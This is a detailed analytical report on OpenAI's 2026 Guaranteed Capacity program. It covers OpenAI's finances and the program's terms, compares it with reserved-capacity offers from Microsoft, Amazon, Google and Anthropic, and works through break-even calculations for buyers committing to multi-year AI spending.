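OpenAI planned to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that would be $120 billion a year, five times its annualised revenue in March, though the spending would presumably start lower and rise. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise too, to more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). To reach that from about $13 billion in 2025, revenue would have to grow by about 85% a year.

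Accounts differ on how firmly OpenAI had promised the $600 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* says the company was locked in by deals that its chief executive, Sam Altman, struck in 2025. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*, describes a plan to spend "as much as" that amount. Friar wrote in January that OpenAI built flexibility into its contracts and committed money in stages as demand appeared. In Roytburg's *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (2026), Munster, a technology investor, likewise said that the compute contracts depended on OpenAI's growth. If they are right, slower growth would also mean smaller bills. An outsider who hasn't seen the contracts can't tell how much of the $600 billion OpenAI could avoid paying.

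### The report of missed targets

On 27 April, three weeks before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and enterprise sales. ChatGPT had also missed a goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had about 900 million in February. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* (2026), the Journal also reported that Friar had told other leaders OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

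According to The Decoder's summary of the report, board members had questioned Altman's drive for more compute. The summary also gives the company's goals for 2026 as $30 billion in revenue and $25 billion in cash burn. Even if OpenAI met its revenue targets, it could use up the $122 billion within three years.

Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They were responding to the suggestion that they disagreed about spending, but they did not address the missed targets, and one of them could still be worried about the bill while agreeing to buy as much as possible. In a public post that Estrada quotes, OpenAI's press office instead pointed to "breakout Codex growth" as a better indicator of where the business was heading.

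The day after the report, shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre agreement with OpenAI, fell about 5%, CoreWeave fell 7% and SoftBank fell nearly 10%. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called this an overreaction. Munster thought the story was true but that people were reading too much into it, since nobody had said whether OpenAI had missed its actual forecasts or more ambitious stretch targets. Munster's firm owns a stake in OpenAI, but his point is fair, because you can tell very little about whether a company can pay its bills from a narrowly missed stretch target.

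Financial results for the same quarter came out in June. Revenue was $5.7 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. To reach $30 billion for the year, OpenAI would need to average $8.1 billion in each of the remaining quarters, 42% more than in the first. It burned through $3.7 billion in cash during the quarter and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. That would last almost five years at the first-quarter rate, or just under three at the $25 billion a year that OpenAI reportedly expected, so the company could pay its bills in May 2026 and any danger lay later in the decade.

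### Scarce supply or assured revenue

In remarks Quartz quoted at the launch, Altman explained Guaranteed Capacity by saying that customers wanted certainty and that the compute shortage would last for some time. There is strong evidence that compute was scarce. Rental prices had risen sharply, customers had booked new chips months ahead, and OpenAI had put aside some of its own projects. The shortage explains why a customer might accept a three-year commitment, especially if it had experienced Anthropic's outages. It also explains why OpenAI would want to know early how much capacity its largest customers needed, because data centres take a long time to build.

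Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the discount. Companies that rent out chips used the shortage to demand both longer contracts and higher prices, whereas OpenAI offered lower prices in exchange for longer contracts. If OpenAI could have sold all its capacity at list price, it had little reason to charge less unless it valued the commitment itself.

OpenAI probably had financial reasons for selling long commitments. It had committed to years of payments, while most of its API customers could cut their spending at any time. A take-or-pay contract shifts part of that risk to the customer. TechRadar described the program as a source of predictable revenue for building data centres. Signed commitments would also appeal to investors before a share sale, and a company that had promised its AI budget to OpenAI for three years would have less to spend on Claude.

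The evidence for this second explanation is less direct, because it comes largely from unnamed sources whose account OpenAI disputed. The launch came soon after the Journal's report, but OpenAI had probably been preparing the program for longer than three weeks. With $73 billion in hand, it didn't need the customers' money at once. Still, the revenue motive explains the discount, which scarcity alone does not. A discount of 30% or more would suggest that OpenAI badly wanted customers to commit, since a seller with customers already queuing would be more likely to offer only a few percent.

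## The launch on 19 May 2026 and the published terms

Sam Altman announced Guaranteed Capacity on X the same day as Google's annual developer keynote. According to Quartz, he called the arrangement a "big win-win" because it would also help OpenAI plan ahead. OpenAI published a short product page and an application form, but no contract or price list.

Under Guaranteed Capacity, customers commit to spending for one to three years. In return, they get a discount and what OpenAI calls "certainty of access to compute based on spend levels". They can spend the money across OpenAI's products. Enterprise customers could already commit to a year of spending, so the longer terms and the assured access were new. OpenAI explained very little about how the access would work.

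### Whether the discount rewards length or size

OpenAI offered "discounts that increase based on annual commitment". Quartz and Curry took this to mean that longer contracts earn larger discounts, and Quartz attributed that reading to OpenAI. TechRadar instead said the price depends on annual spending.

Suppose two companies each commit $30 million, one over three years at $10 million a year and the other in a single year. The three-year customer gets the better price if the discount grows with the length of the commitment, but the one-year customer does if it grows with annual spending. If annual spending sets the discount, a company that has settled on $10 million a year would pay the same price on any term, and would sign for three years only to secure the capacity.

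OpenAI probably meant annual spending, since its Fast mode FAQ uses "annual commitment" as shorthand for a customer's "annual Enterprise spend commitment". Its earlier products don't settle the question, because Reserved Capacity was cheaper on a longer term, while the 2024 provisioned throughput offer based discounts on the size of the commitment. The new program could also base discounts on both length and size. Quartz may have learned more from OpenAI than the page contains, or its reporter may have paraphrased the same sentence loosely.

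Whether the discount depends on commitment length or annual spending matters for judging why OpenAI launched the program. With a discount for length, OpenAI would give up some revenue to know more about its income in 2028. A discount for annual spending is an ordinary volume discount, which a large customer could get by signing for one year. That would be much less useful to a company whose computing bills stretch to the end of the decade, and would weaken the case that OpenAI was using the discount to secure long-term revenue.

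### How much access the money secures

OpenAI tied access to spending but published no rate for converting dollars into tokens per minute, a serious omission for any customer with uneven traffic.

The imaginary customer averages 1 million tokens per minute and peaks at 5 million. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists the company's flagship model of that spring at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. *Public LLM API Prices* recorded the same prices on 7 May, twelve days before the launch. If the customer has the same mix of input and output as Nixon and colleagues' platform, and no cached input, it pays an average of $6.63 per million tokens, or about $3.5 million a year before any discount.

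A $3.5 million commitment spread evenly over the year pays for exactly the customer's average traffic. If OpenAI guarantees access only at that even rate, most of the traffic in the busiest minute falls outside the guarantee. To cover the peak, the customer would have to commit to $17.4 million, five times what it expects to use. But if OpenAI lets customers briefly run at five times their average spending, $3.5 million is enough. Two contracts with the same discount could therefore differ fivefold in cost to this customer.

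OpenAI's page mentions "guaranteed spend allocations", which suggests that OpenAI measured the guarantee in dollars, but the application form had options in tokens per minute. The sales team presumably converted between the two for each customer.

### Dedicated or shared capacity

A website that copies links from Hacker News stored OpenAI's product page twice. In the copy submitted first, OpenAI offers "dedicated capacity for production systems, customer-facing applications, and AI agents". In the later copy, it offers "guaranteed access to shared capacity" for the same uses. The terms are otherwise identical, so OpenAI apparently changed only this phrase.

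OpenAI had sold dedicated capacity before, under the name Reserved Capacity. Those customers had their own instances, which OpenAI distinguished from its "shared capacity models". A buyer who knew that product could have taken "dedicated capacity" to promise the same control over instances and the same charges during periods of low use.

With shared capacity, OpenAI only promises to have room for the customer's requests on chips that others also use. This costs OpenAI less to provide, so it can more easily offer a discount. But the customer has no instances to inspect, so it may not find out whether the capacity is there until it needs it. Guaranteed access would not by itself guarantee speed either, because an accepted request can still be slow if the servers are busy.

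OpenAI could also promise more shared capacity than it keeps available, assuming that customers' usage will peak at different times. If it guaranteed 100 million tokens per minute to each of ten customers, and each normally used 20 million, it might set aside 400 million instead of the full billion. That would be enough on most days, but if all ten peaked at once, OpenAI would be 600 million short. Airlines that overbook flights have rules for who loses a seat and what compensation they get. OpenAI has published no such rules for Guaranteed Capacity, and it hasn't disclosed whether it oversells.

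The later wording is probably more accurate, because customers can spend their commitment on ChatGPT and Codex, whereas a dedicated instance runs one model for one customer. OpenAI may have first used "dedicated" loosely to mean capacity set aside for the program. Either way, a buyer that needed its own instances would have had to get them written into the contract.

### Spending across products, models and clouds

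The wide choice of products is the clearest improvement on OpenAI's earlier reservations, which tied customers to particular models. How quickly a customer uses up its commitment still depends heavily on the model it chooses. *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity* (2026), a guide for teams that use Codex from the command line, gives OpenAI's rates in Codex credits. A million input tokens cost 125 credits on GPT-5.5 and 18.75 on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so moving routine work to the smaller model cuts its cost by about 85%. That helps a company on a tight budget, but it leaves a company that has committed to too much with even more to spend.

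Customers can spend the money on any product, but the guarantee of access may not cover every product equally. Suppose a company commits to $12 million a year and spends $4 million of it on ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI might guarantee API access at the level for the full $12 million, or only for the remaining $8 million. OpenAI didn't say which, or what guaranteed access would mean for a ChatGPT subscriber, who doesn't buy tokens per minute.

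Customers could also use their allocations "across supported cloud providers and model families", but OpenAI did not name them. The Codex guide warned that the commitment might not cover traffic sent through other companies' services, such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS customers can use models from several developers. This warning was a guess, and OpenAI's mention of cloud providers suggests that at least some of this traffic would count. A company that buys most of its software through one cloud provider would have needed to know whether that provider was supported before signing.

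### A limited allocation and a promise to ChatGPT users

Altman said the program would be available "until we sell out of our current allocation" and that OpenAI planned to offer it again. Curry said OpenAI would serve customers in the order they came, and that further sales would depend on interest and available capacity.

OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the allocation, so customers couldn't check any claim by a salesperson that it was nearly gone. Fear of missing out would push some companies to sign before they had a good forecast of their needs. Still, the limit is mild evidence that OpenAI took the guarantee seriously, because a company that only wanted spending commitments would have had less reason to cap them.

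Altman also promised to keep enough capacity for OpenAI's own products, including ChatGPT and Codex, partly to address ChatGPT users' worry that businesses with long contracts would crowd them out. He made no comparable promise to pay-as-you-go API customers. If OpenAI ran short of capacity and kept its other commitments, it would refuse more of these customers' requests unless it took chips away from its own research. Guaranteed Capacity could therefore make the ordinary API less dependable and give more customers a reason to buy a guarantee. New data centres would ease the problem, and Altman wrote that "our intention remains to build as much compute as fast as we can".

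In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for its new model, Astra, was straining its systems. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI had already expanded its available compute 9.5-fold since 2023. It is debatable whether the pause broke Altman's promise. Turning away new subscribers helps protect the service for existing ones, but OpenAI didn't have enough capacity for everyone willing to pay. No public information shows whether the capacity it had sold in advance contributed to the shortage.

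### The application form and a billion tokens per minute

The form had questions about companies' cloud providers, production workload growth, multi-year needs and estimated monthly usage, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI is turning compute access into a product with Guaranteed Capacity*. It also had a question about data residency, the requirement that a company's data stay in a particular country or region. OpenAI can't use spare chips elsewhere to serve customers with that requirement.

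Applicants could choose a capacity above 1 billion tokens per minute. OpenAI could use this figure and monthly usage to estimate how uneven a company's traffic is.

At full use, 1 billion tokens per minute comes to 43.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The table shows what those tokens would cost at list price under different assumptions. The two mixed rows use the input-to-output ratio on Nixon and colleagues' platform, but the 80% share of cached input is invented.

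| Tokens used | Average price per million | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, cached input only | $0.50 | $21.6 million |
| GPT-5.4, uncached input only | $2.50 | $108 million |
| GPT-5.5, mixed, 80% of input cached | $3.27 | $141 million |
| GPT-5.5, uncached input only | $5.00 | $216 million |
| GPT-5.5, mixed, no caching | $6.63 | $286 million |
| GPT-5.5, output only | $30.00 | $1.3 billion |

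Caching lowers the cost considerably, especially for agents. OpenAI's revenue also suggests that its customers paid well below the uncached GPT-5.5 prices on average. In March it earned a little over $800 million from businesses, while its APIs processed about 15 billion tokens per minute. Even if all the business revenue came from the API, customers paid an average of only about $1.23 per million tokens. At that price, 1 billion tokens per minute would cost $53 million for 30 days. The March figures predate GPT-5.5, which costs twice as much as GPT-5.4, so a customer using the newer model would probably have paid more.

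Very few companies could have used a billion tokens per minute. A bill of $286 million would have been about a third of what all of OpenAI's business customers together paid in March. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman says that the heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone outside the company uses even more. It would take 432 people like OpenAI's heaviest user to reach a billion tokens per minute. OpenAI may have included the option for companies with very high peaks in usage, or companies that build its models into products with millions of users. Listing the option on a form also didn't oblige OpenAI to grant it.

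The Codex guide suggests that companies spending more than $50,000 a month on the API probably need Guaranteed Capacity if they can't tolerate interruptions. This threshold seems far too low. At $6.63 per million tokens, a company spending that much would average about 175,000 tokens per minute. Even five times that, about 875,000, would be far below the 40 million per minute that OpenAI's highest paid tier allowed in December 2026. The company could still suffer interruptions when the whole service was overloaded, but it would have little use for a higher limit.

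By 21 November 2026, the form's web address led to OpenAI's description of Reserved Tier, a reservation for one specific model. OpenAI had evidently stopped taking applications for Guaranteed Capacity there. It may have sold the whole allocation or decided to sell capacity differently. The change doesn't mean it cancelled contracts it had already signed.

### What OpenAI left unpublished

OpenAI did not publish a discount rate or a minimum commitment. A company had to ask the sales team whether it was large enough to apply and how much it would save, and it could not compare the answer with what other customers were getting.

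OpenAI also published no remedy for failing to provide the capacity. In mid-June, the Codex guide still listed speed, availability and penalties among the undocumented terms. Some of OpenAI's Enterprise agreements provide credits when it misses a speed target, so private contracts under the program may have included something similar. An ordinary uptime promise would not be enough, because the service as a whole could still count as up if OpenAI refused a fifth of one customer's requests during that customer's busiest hour. The contract would need to count refusals and delays for that customer while it was within its guaranteed rate.

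The treatment of unused spending could change the bill substantially. Suppose a company commits to $12 million a year for two years, then uses $8 million worth in the first year and $16 million worth in the second, at its discounted prices. If OpenAI counts spending over the whole term, the company pays $24 million. If OpenAI counts each year separately, the company pays $28 million, made up of the $12 million minimum in the first year and $16 million in the second. The term "annual commitment" may mean that each year counts separately, but OpenAI didn't say so explicitly.

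Rights to new models were unclear too. The Codex guide says customers could spend their commitment on models released during the term, but its source for this is another website. OpenAI itself promised only "flexibility to evolve" across supported model families. Even a firm right to use new models would not settle how much a customer could use them. Since GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, a customer with a guarantee in dollars could have sent only half as many tokens per minute after switching.

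New models can also come with weaker terms. OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode without the speed commitment it gave for GPT-5.6 and earlier models. It also didn't support EU data residency for Astra in Fast mode, although it did for three other GPT-6 models. A European company that had signed for three years in May and had to keep its data in the EU would therefore have been unable to use Astra in Fast mode, even with plenty of its commitment left.

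## Google's spending plans that day and the reserved capacity rivals sell

Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference, on the day OpenAI launched Guaranteed Capacity. According to Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026), an edited transcript of the chief executive's keynote, Google expected to spend about $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects that year, up from $31 billion in 2022. Nearly all of that goes on data centres, chips and other technical infrastructure. Oreskovic and Goldman (2026) report in *Google’s I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt* that spending on this scale worried some investors, but that Pichai showed the figures on a giant screen.

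No source shows that OpenAI timed its launch as a response to Google. Pichai presented his figures the same day, so OpenAI can't have designed the program in reply to them, and he announced no competing capacity reservations. OpenAI may have picked the date to draw some attention from the conference, but that is a guess.

### How large a billion tokens per minute is

Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier. About 19 billion tokens a minute passed through its APIs, which comes to 821 trillion over 30 days, or roughly a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in Search, which have more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

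The top option on OpenAI's application form starts at 1 billion tokens per minute. If a customer reserved that much and used all of it, its usage would equal about 5% of Google's API traffic. Google's API figure is about a quarter higher than the 15 billion tokens per minute that OpenAI reported at the end of March. But OpenAI's figure was seven weeks old by then and its usage was growing quickly, so it is unclear which company had more API traffic in May.

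Pichai's other figures give mixed evidence on whether any single customer needs that much. More than 375 Google Cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the past 12 months. A trillion tokens a year averages only 1.9 million a minute, so a customer at that threshold would have to increase its usage more than 500-fold to reach a billion a minute. Pichai also said that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day, or 694 million a minute. That is not far below a billion if he meant each company separately, but no single company was close if he meant all of them together.

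He used the trillion-a-day figure to sell a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. He said many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets" in May. He estimated that moving 80% of a trillion daily tokens to Flash from other leading models would save over $1 billion a year, or about $3.40 per million tokens moved. Google was offering customers lower bills for switching models, whereas OpenAI offered them in exchange for a commitment to stay. A company that had already committed most of its AI budget to OpenAI would have had difficulty accepting Google's offer.

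### The joint venture with Blackstone

On 18 May, the day before the conference, the investment firm Blackstone (2026) announced a joint venture with Google to rent out TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Blackstone's funds committed an initial $5 billion of equity. The new company expects to have its first 500 megawatts of capacity, about a quarter of the compute OpenAI had in 2025, running in 2027. Google will supply the chips, software and services, and one of its executives, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, will run the company.

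The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud* and SiliconANGLE's *Google, Blackstone launch AI infrastructure joint venture* (2026) both put the total investment at about $25 billion including debt. If all of it pays for the first 500 megawatts, the cost is $50 billion per gigawatt, though some of the money may be for later expansion.

The venture doesn't compete directly with Guaranteed Capacity, because its customers will rent chips and run their own software on them, whereas OpenAI's customers pay to use finished models. The Next Web describes CoreWeave as the closest competitor. It also reports that Google had sold so much TPU capacity to outside customers that its own AI researchers were queuing for chips. The venture lets Google expand the supply while Blackstone and its lenders provide much of the money.

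### How Google and OpenAI pay for capacity

Google can pay for most of its expansion from its existing business. In a June presentation to investors, its parent company, Alphabet (2026), reported operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs, of $174 billion over the previous 12 months. That is $6 billion to $16 billion less than its planned capital spending for 2026. Alphabet also had $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and its debt had since risen to just over $100 billion.

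Even so, Alphabet was no longer relying on cash flow and borrowing alone. It was raising about $85 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway. It had enough cash to cover the gap for 2026, so it was probably preparing for 2027, when it expects capital spending to rise significantly.

OpenAI has no established business like Google's advertising to fund its computing. It depends on investors, some of them its own suppliers, and on companies such as Oracle that build or equip data centres and charge OpenAI for using them over several years. Guaranteed Capacity adds customers' commitments to that support. If demand for AI grew more slowly than expected, Google could keep paying for underused data centres out of its advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI would have to raise more money or renegotiate with its suppliers. OpenAI therefore has more to gain than Google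 from getting customers to commit early.

Google's customers also sign long commitments, so such commitments are not in themselves a sign of financial weakness. At the end of March, Google Cloud had a $462 billion backlog of business that customers had contracted for and Google had not yet delivered, nearly double the amount three months earlier. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months, which leaves more than $200 billion for later years. Some of the backlog probably comes from AI developers renting chips. The Next Web mentions an agreement with Anthropic worth at least $40 billion.

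### What rivals sell

Businesses could already reserve capacity for AI models elsewhere. The table below compares Guaranteed Capacity with four other offers. Its main sources are Microsoft's billing guide, AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*, Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* and Anthropic's *Service tiers*. By November 2026 Anthropic had stopped selling its offer, Priority Tier, so its row gives the terms for existing customers.

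| Provider | Unit sold | Shortest and longest term | Discount | Changing models | Use above the reserved amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Provisioned throughput unit (PTU), a general measure of processing capacity | Hourly; one year | Up to 64% for a month or 70% for a year, off the hourly rate | Any supported model, including other developers' | Microsoft limits requests; extra units cost the hourly rate |
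| Amazon Bedrock, Reserved tier | 1,000 tokens per minute, with input and output separate | One month; three months | None published | No rule published | Moves to the standard service |
| Google Cloud | Generative AI scale unit (GSU), a set throughput for each model | One week; one year | No percentage in the ordering guide | Only among one developer's models | Moves to pay-as-you-go, or Google refuses it if the buyer prefers |
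| Anthropic, Priority Tier (no longer sold) | Input and output tokens per minute | One month; one year | Larger for longer terms; amounts unpublished | Tied to one model version | Moves to the standard service |
| OpenAI, Guaranteed Capacity | Dollars of annual spending | One year; three years | Grows with annual commitment; amounts unpublished | Can spend across products and model families | Unpublished |

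An Azure Reservation, despite its name, is only a discount. To secure capacity, a customer creates a deployment with a chosen number of units. Microsoft holds that capacity and charges for it by the hour, even if the customer sends no requests. The customer can then buy a reservation, which lowers the price of those units for a month or a year. Microsoft advises customers to create the deployment first, since a customer that bought the reservation first could end up paying for units it can't deploy. AWS separates price from capacity in much the same way for ordinary servers.

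An Azure customer also can't save money by shrinking its deployment every night. The capacity it gives up returns to a shared pool, and there may not be enough left in the morning.

Microsoft says in a reply on its help forum that a unit costs $260 for a month or $2,652 for a year, which is 15% less than twelve monthly terms. OpenAI charged almost exactly the same per compute unit for Reserved Capacity. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because OpenAI first offered dedicated instances on Azure, but a unit may not be the same amount of hardware at both companies.

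The discounts of up to 64% and 70% that Microsoft advertised in a blog post are less generous than they look. They are consistent with a comparison to an hourly price of about $1 per unit, which Microsoft recommends only for tests and other short-term use. At that price, a monthly reservation pays for itself after 11 days. The percentages don't show the savings over paying per token, which depend on how many tokens a unit can handle. In one test Microsoft described, 25 units running GPT-4o reached their limit at 62,500 input and 50,000 output tokens per minute. Those units would cost $6,500 a month at the forum price. Microsoft recommends that customers run a similar test with their own prompts before committing.

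AWS is more specific about quantity, selling tokens per minute on Bedrock starting at 100,000 for input and 10,000 for output. AWS doesn't list a price in its description of the tier, and customers have to go through their account team.

### Traffic above the reservation

Amazon, Google and Anthropic all move requests that exceed a customer's reserved capacity to their ordinary shared service by default. These requests have no reserved capacity and may arrive when the shared service is full, so AWS overstates the benefit when it describes this as "ensuring uninterrupted operations" in *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). In separate guidance, AWS suggests using the Reserved tier for baseline traffic, the standard service for moderate bursts and the more expensive Priority tier for critical peaks. Priority requests go ahead of standard ones in the queue,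 but AWS doesn't set capacity aside for them.

Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput* lists one unit on Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2,690 tokens per second, or about 161,000 per minute. To decide what counts as excess, Google checks a customer's total usage over a short window instead of every second. The window lasts up to 120 seconds for the smallest purchases, 5 to 30 seconds for medium ones and 1 to 5 seconds for those of about 50 units or more. A customer can briefly go far above its rate if it sends little during the rest of the window.

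This would help with bursts of two or three seconds, like those Lai and colleagues measured, but would barely help with a busy minute. Suppose the imaginary customer that averages 1 million tokens per minute buys seven units, just enough for its average. If every token counts equally, the units cover about 565,000 tokens in 30 seconds. At its peak of 5 million tokens per minute, the customer sends 2.5 million in that time, so more than three quarters would go to the shared service. The customer would need 31 units to cover the peak.

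Anthropic's Priority Tier requests also counted towards the customer's ordinary rate limits, according to an older Chinese version of its documentation, *服务层级*. Anthropic could therefore refuse a request even when the customer had reserved capacity left. Bedrock keeps reserved capacity separate from the ordinary quota.

### Changing models during the term

Azure gives buyers the most freedom here. In an example from Microsoft's billing guide, a customer has a discount on 500 units and uses 300 of them for OpenAI's models. The customer then deploys DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese developer, on another 300 units. The discount automatically covers 200 of these, and the customer pays the hourly rate for the other 100.

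On Google Cloud, a customer can move reserved capacity from one Gemini model to another but not from Gemini to Claude. Google usually makes the change within ten business days but can't promise a date. The customer can't cancel and keeps paying even if the model is discontinued, so it needs to switch before then.

Anthropic's customers were worst off because each commitment covered only one version of one model. Priority Tier doesn't support Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or several other recent models. A company that signed a one-year commitment in spring 2026 may therefore have reserved capacity only on models that Anthropic has since replaced.

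Anthropic was probably still selling Priority Tier when OpenAI launched its program. The older Chinese page still offers the tier and lists Claude Opus 4.8, while Google compared its new model with Opus 4.7 in its May keynote. Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the tier isn't public. A compute shortage would be a natural explanation, since a company can't easily promise chips it doesn't have to spare. In April, Anthropic had already begun requiring monthly spending commitments from enterprise customers as they renewed their contracts, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*. At the time, it was having trouble supplying its existing customers.

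Amazon's older product, described in AWS's *Provisioned Throughput*, offered commitments of one or six months, but it doesn't cover recent standard models, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. The newer Reserved tier, which AWS introduced with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), has a shorter maximum term of three months. By contrast, companies that rent out chips were demanding longer contracts in early 2026, so a shortage doesn't always lead sellers to offer long terms. AWS may have wanted to avoid long commitments while models and prices were changing quickly.

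### What was new in OpenAI's offer

The three-year term was new for AI model reservations. None of the four rivals lists one longer than a year, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* still had only monthly and annual reservations in November 2026. Three-year terms were already established elsewhere in cloud computing, as with AWS's Reserved Instances, and Google's backlog shows that large customers sign long contracts privately.

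OpenAI also went further than its rivals by letting customers spend one commitment across different products and clouds. A reservation on Azure, Bedrock or Google Cloud works only on that company's cloud and doesn't cover products like a ChatGPT subscription. The closest equivalent is Microsoft's Agent Pre-Purchase Plan. Licensing School's *Updates to the Agent Pre-Purchase Plan* describes it as a single pool of funds, bought at a discount, that customers have a year to spend on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Foundry, its platform for AI models. But the plan is a type of Azure Reservation, so it presumably lowers the price without securing capacity, whereas OpenAI promised to do both with one commitment.

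OpenAI's customers gained the freedom to change models, which Azure's customers already had. Rivals also already gave discounts to customers who committed. OpenAI's offer was vaguer than those of Amazon and Google, which specify the throughput a customer gets for each unit.

In August, Google introduced Gemini Enterprise Flexible Savings Plans, which give customers 10% off in return for a monthly spending commitment, according to FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). A customer deciding whether to commit to OpenAI for three years could use that discount as a benchmark. If OpenAI also offered about 10%, assured access would have to justify the much longer commitment.

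## What a commitment is worth to a buyer, and who bears the risk

OpenAI hasn't published the discount on Guaranteed Capacity, so the examples below assume 15%, roughly the gap between the three-month and one-year prices of the old Reserved Capacity. Customers may get a larger or smaller discount.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a company commits to a year of use worth $10 million at list price. With 15% off, it owes at least $8.5 million. If it uses the full amount, it saves $1.5 million. If it uses only $7 million worth, it still pays $8.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than pay-as-you-go would have cost.

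Let $C$ be the commitment at list price, $d$ the discount and $u$ the utilisation, here the share of the commitment that the company uses over the year. Pay-as-you-go costs $uC$. The commitment costs $(1-d)C$, however much of it the company uses. On price alone, the commitment is cheaper only if

$$u > 1 - d$$

At 15% off, a buyer has to use more than 85% of its commitment to save money, and at 10% off, the discount on Google's savings plan, more than 90%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the commitment, so a large customer has a lower one only if it gets a larger discount.

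The company has to sign before it knows how much it will use. Each extra dollar of use it commits to costs 85 cents for certain and saves a dollar only if the company needs that use. It should therefore commit only to use that it is at least 85% sure of, which can be far below its forecast. If its use is equally likely to be $7 million or $13 million, its average forecast is $10 million. Committing to $10 million is equally likely to save or lose $1.5 million, while committing to $7 million saves $1.05 million either way. This assumes that use beyond the commitment costs the list price. If OpenAI discounts that use too, the company has even less reason to commit beyond the minimum that earns the discount.

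A yearly commitment in dollars is easier to use up than one in tokens per minute, because heavy use on some days can offset light use on others. Businesses' token use is steady during the working week and falls sharply at weekends, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), which draws on records from the corporate card company Ramp. A company that used its full reserved rate every minute from Monday to Friday would still have to run at nearly half that rate at weekends to use 85% of its reservation. A dollar commitment loses this advantage if OpenAI guarantees access only at an even rate of spending. The imaginary customer that commits to enough for its peak would then use only 20% of its commitment, and no plausible discount would make up for that.

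### The value of avoiding refused requests

Some buyers will accept a loss on price because refused requests cost them more. Let $r$ be the share of the company's use that the ordinary API would refuse for lack of capacity, and $k$ the company's loss on each dollar's worth of refused requests, after subtracting the dollar it didn't have to pay. The commitment is then worthwhile if

$$u > \frac{1-d}{1+rk}$$

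If the API refuses 1% of the company's use and the company loses $20 for each dollar's worth refused, the threshold falls from 85% to 71%. At GPT-5.5's prices, a dollar paid for about 24 average requests, so a $20 loss is about 83 cents per request, which is plausible for a shop whose customers leave when its assistant doesn't answer. If the API refuses only 0.1% and the company loses $5 for each dollar's worth refused, the threshold falls only to 84.6%.

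A company whose software can retry an hour later loses almost nothing when capacity is short. Batch processing is also a better way for it to save money than a commitment, because moving 30% of its work to half-price batches would cut its bill by 15%.

If a tenth of the company's requests are urgent and it pays double to run them in Fast mode, its bill for $10 million of use rises to $11 million. Compared with that bill, the commitment breaks even at 77% utilisation. But Fast mode adds no capacity, so the two products aren't equivalent.

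The buyer also has to allow for the chance that OpenAI fails to deliver. In the May 2025 version of its standard services agreement, OpenAI generally excludes liability for lost profits and caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the guarantee failed on the busiest day of the year, the shop would bear most of the loss unless its order form included a better remedy. The version for US government buyers gives the order form precedence over the standard terms, so a large customer should try to negotiate the remedy there.

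### When list prices fall

A buyer who fixes a price for three years is also betting that list prices won't fall too far. Suppose they fall 30% a year. Tokens that cost $1 in the first year would cost 70 cents in the second and 49 cents in the third, an average of 73 cents. A company that fixed its price at 85 cents would save money in the first year, but in the third it would pay 73% more than a customer without a commitment. With steady use over the three years, the company saves money overall only if list prices fall by less than about 16% a year.

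With a discount on the current list price, the company always pays 15% less per token than it would without a commitment, but it still bears a risk if prices fall. Its minimum is a fixed dollar amount, which it uses up more slowly as tokens get cheaper. If its needs stay the same, it uses $5.95 million of its $8.5 million minimum in the second year and about $4.2 million in the third, but owes the full minimum in both years.

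The table shows the total cost over three years when list prices fall 30% a year. In the second row, the company's token use grows 43% a year, just enough to offset the lower prices. With the fixed price, it buys tokens beyond its original volume at the current list price.

| Token use | Pay-as-you-go | Price fixed at signing | 15% off the current list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $21.9 million | $25.5 million | $25.5 million |
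| Grows 43% a year | $30.0 million | $33.6 million | $25.5 million |

If token use stays the same, both contracts cost $3.6 million more than pay-as-you-go. The discount on the current price pays off only if token use grows by more than about 20% a year. A buyer that doesn't expect its use to grow that fast should ask for a minimum that falls with list prices. If its use stayed the same, it would then pay $18.6 million, and OpenAI would bear the risk of falling prices.

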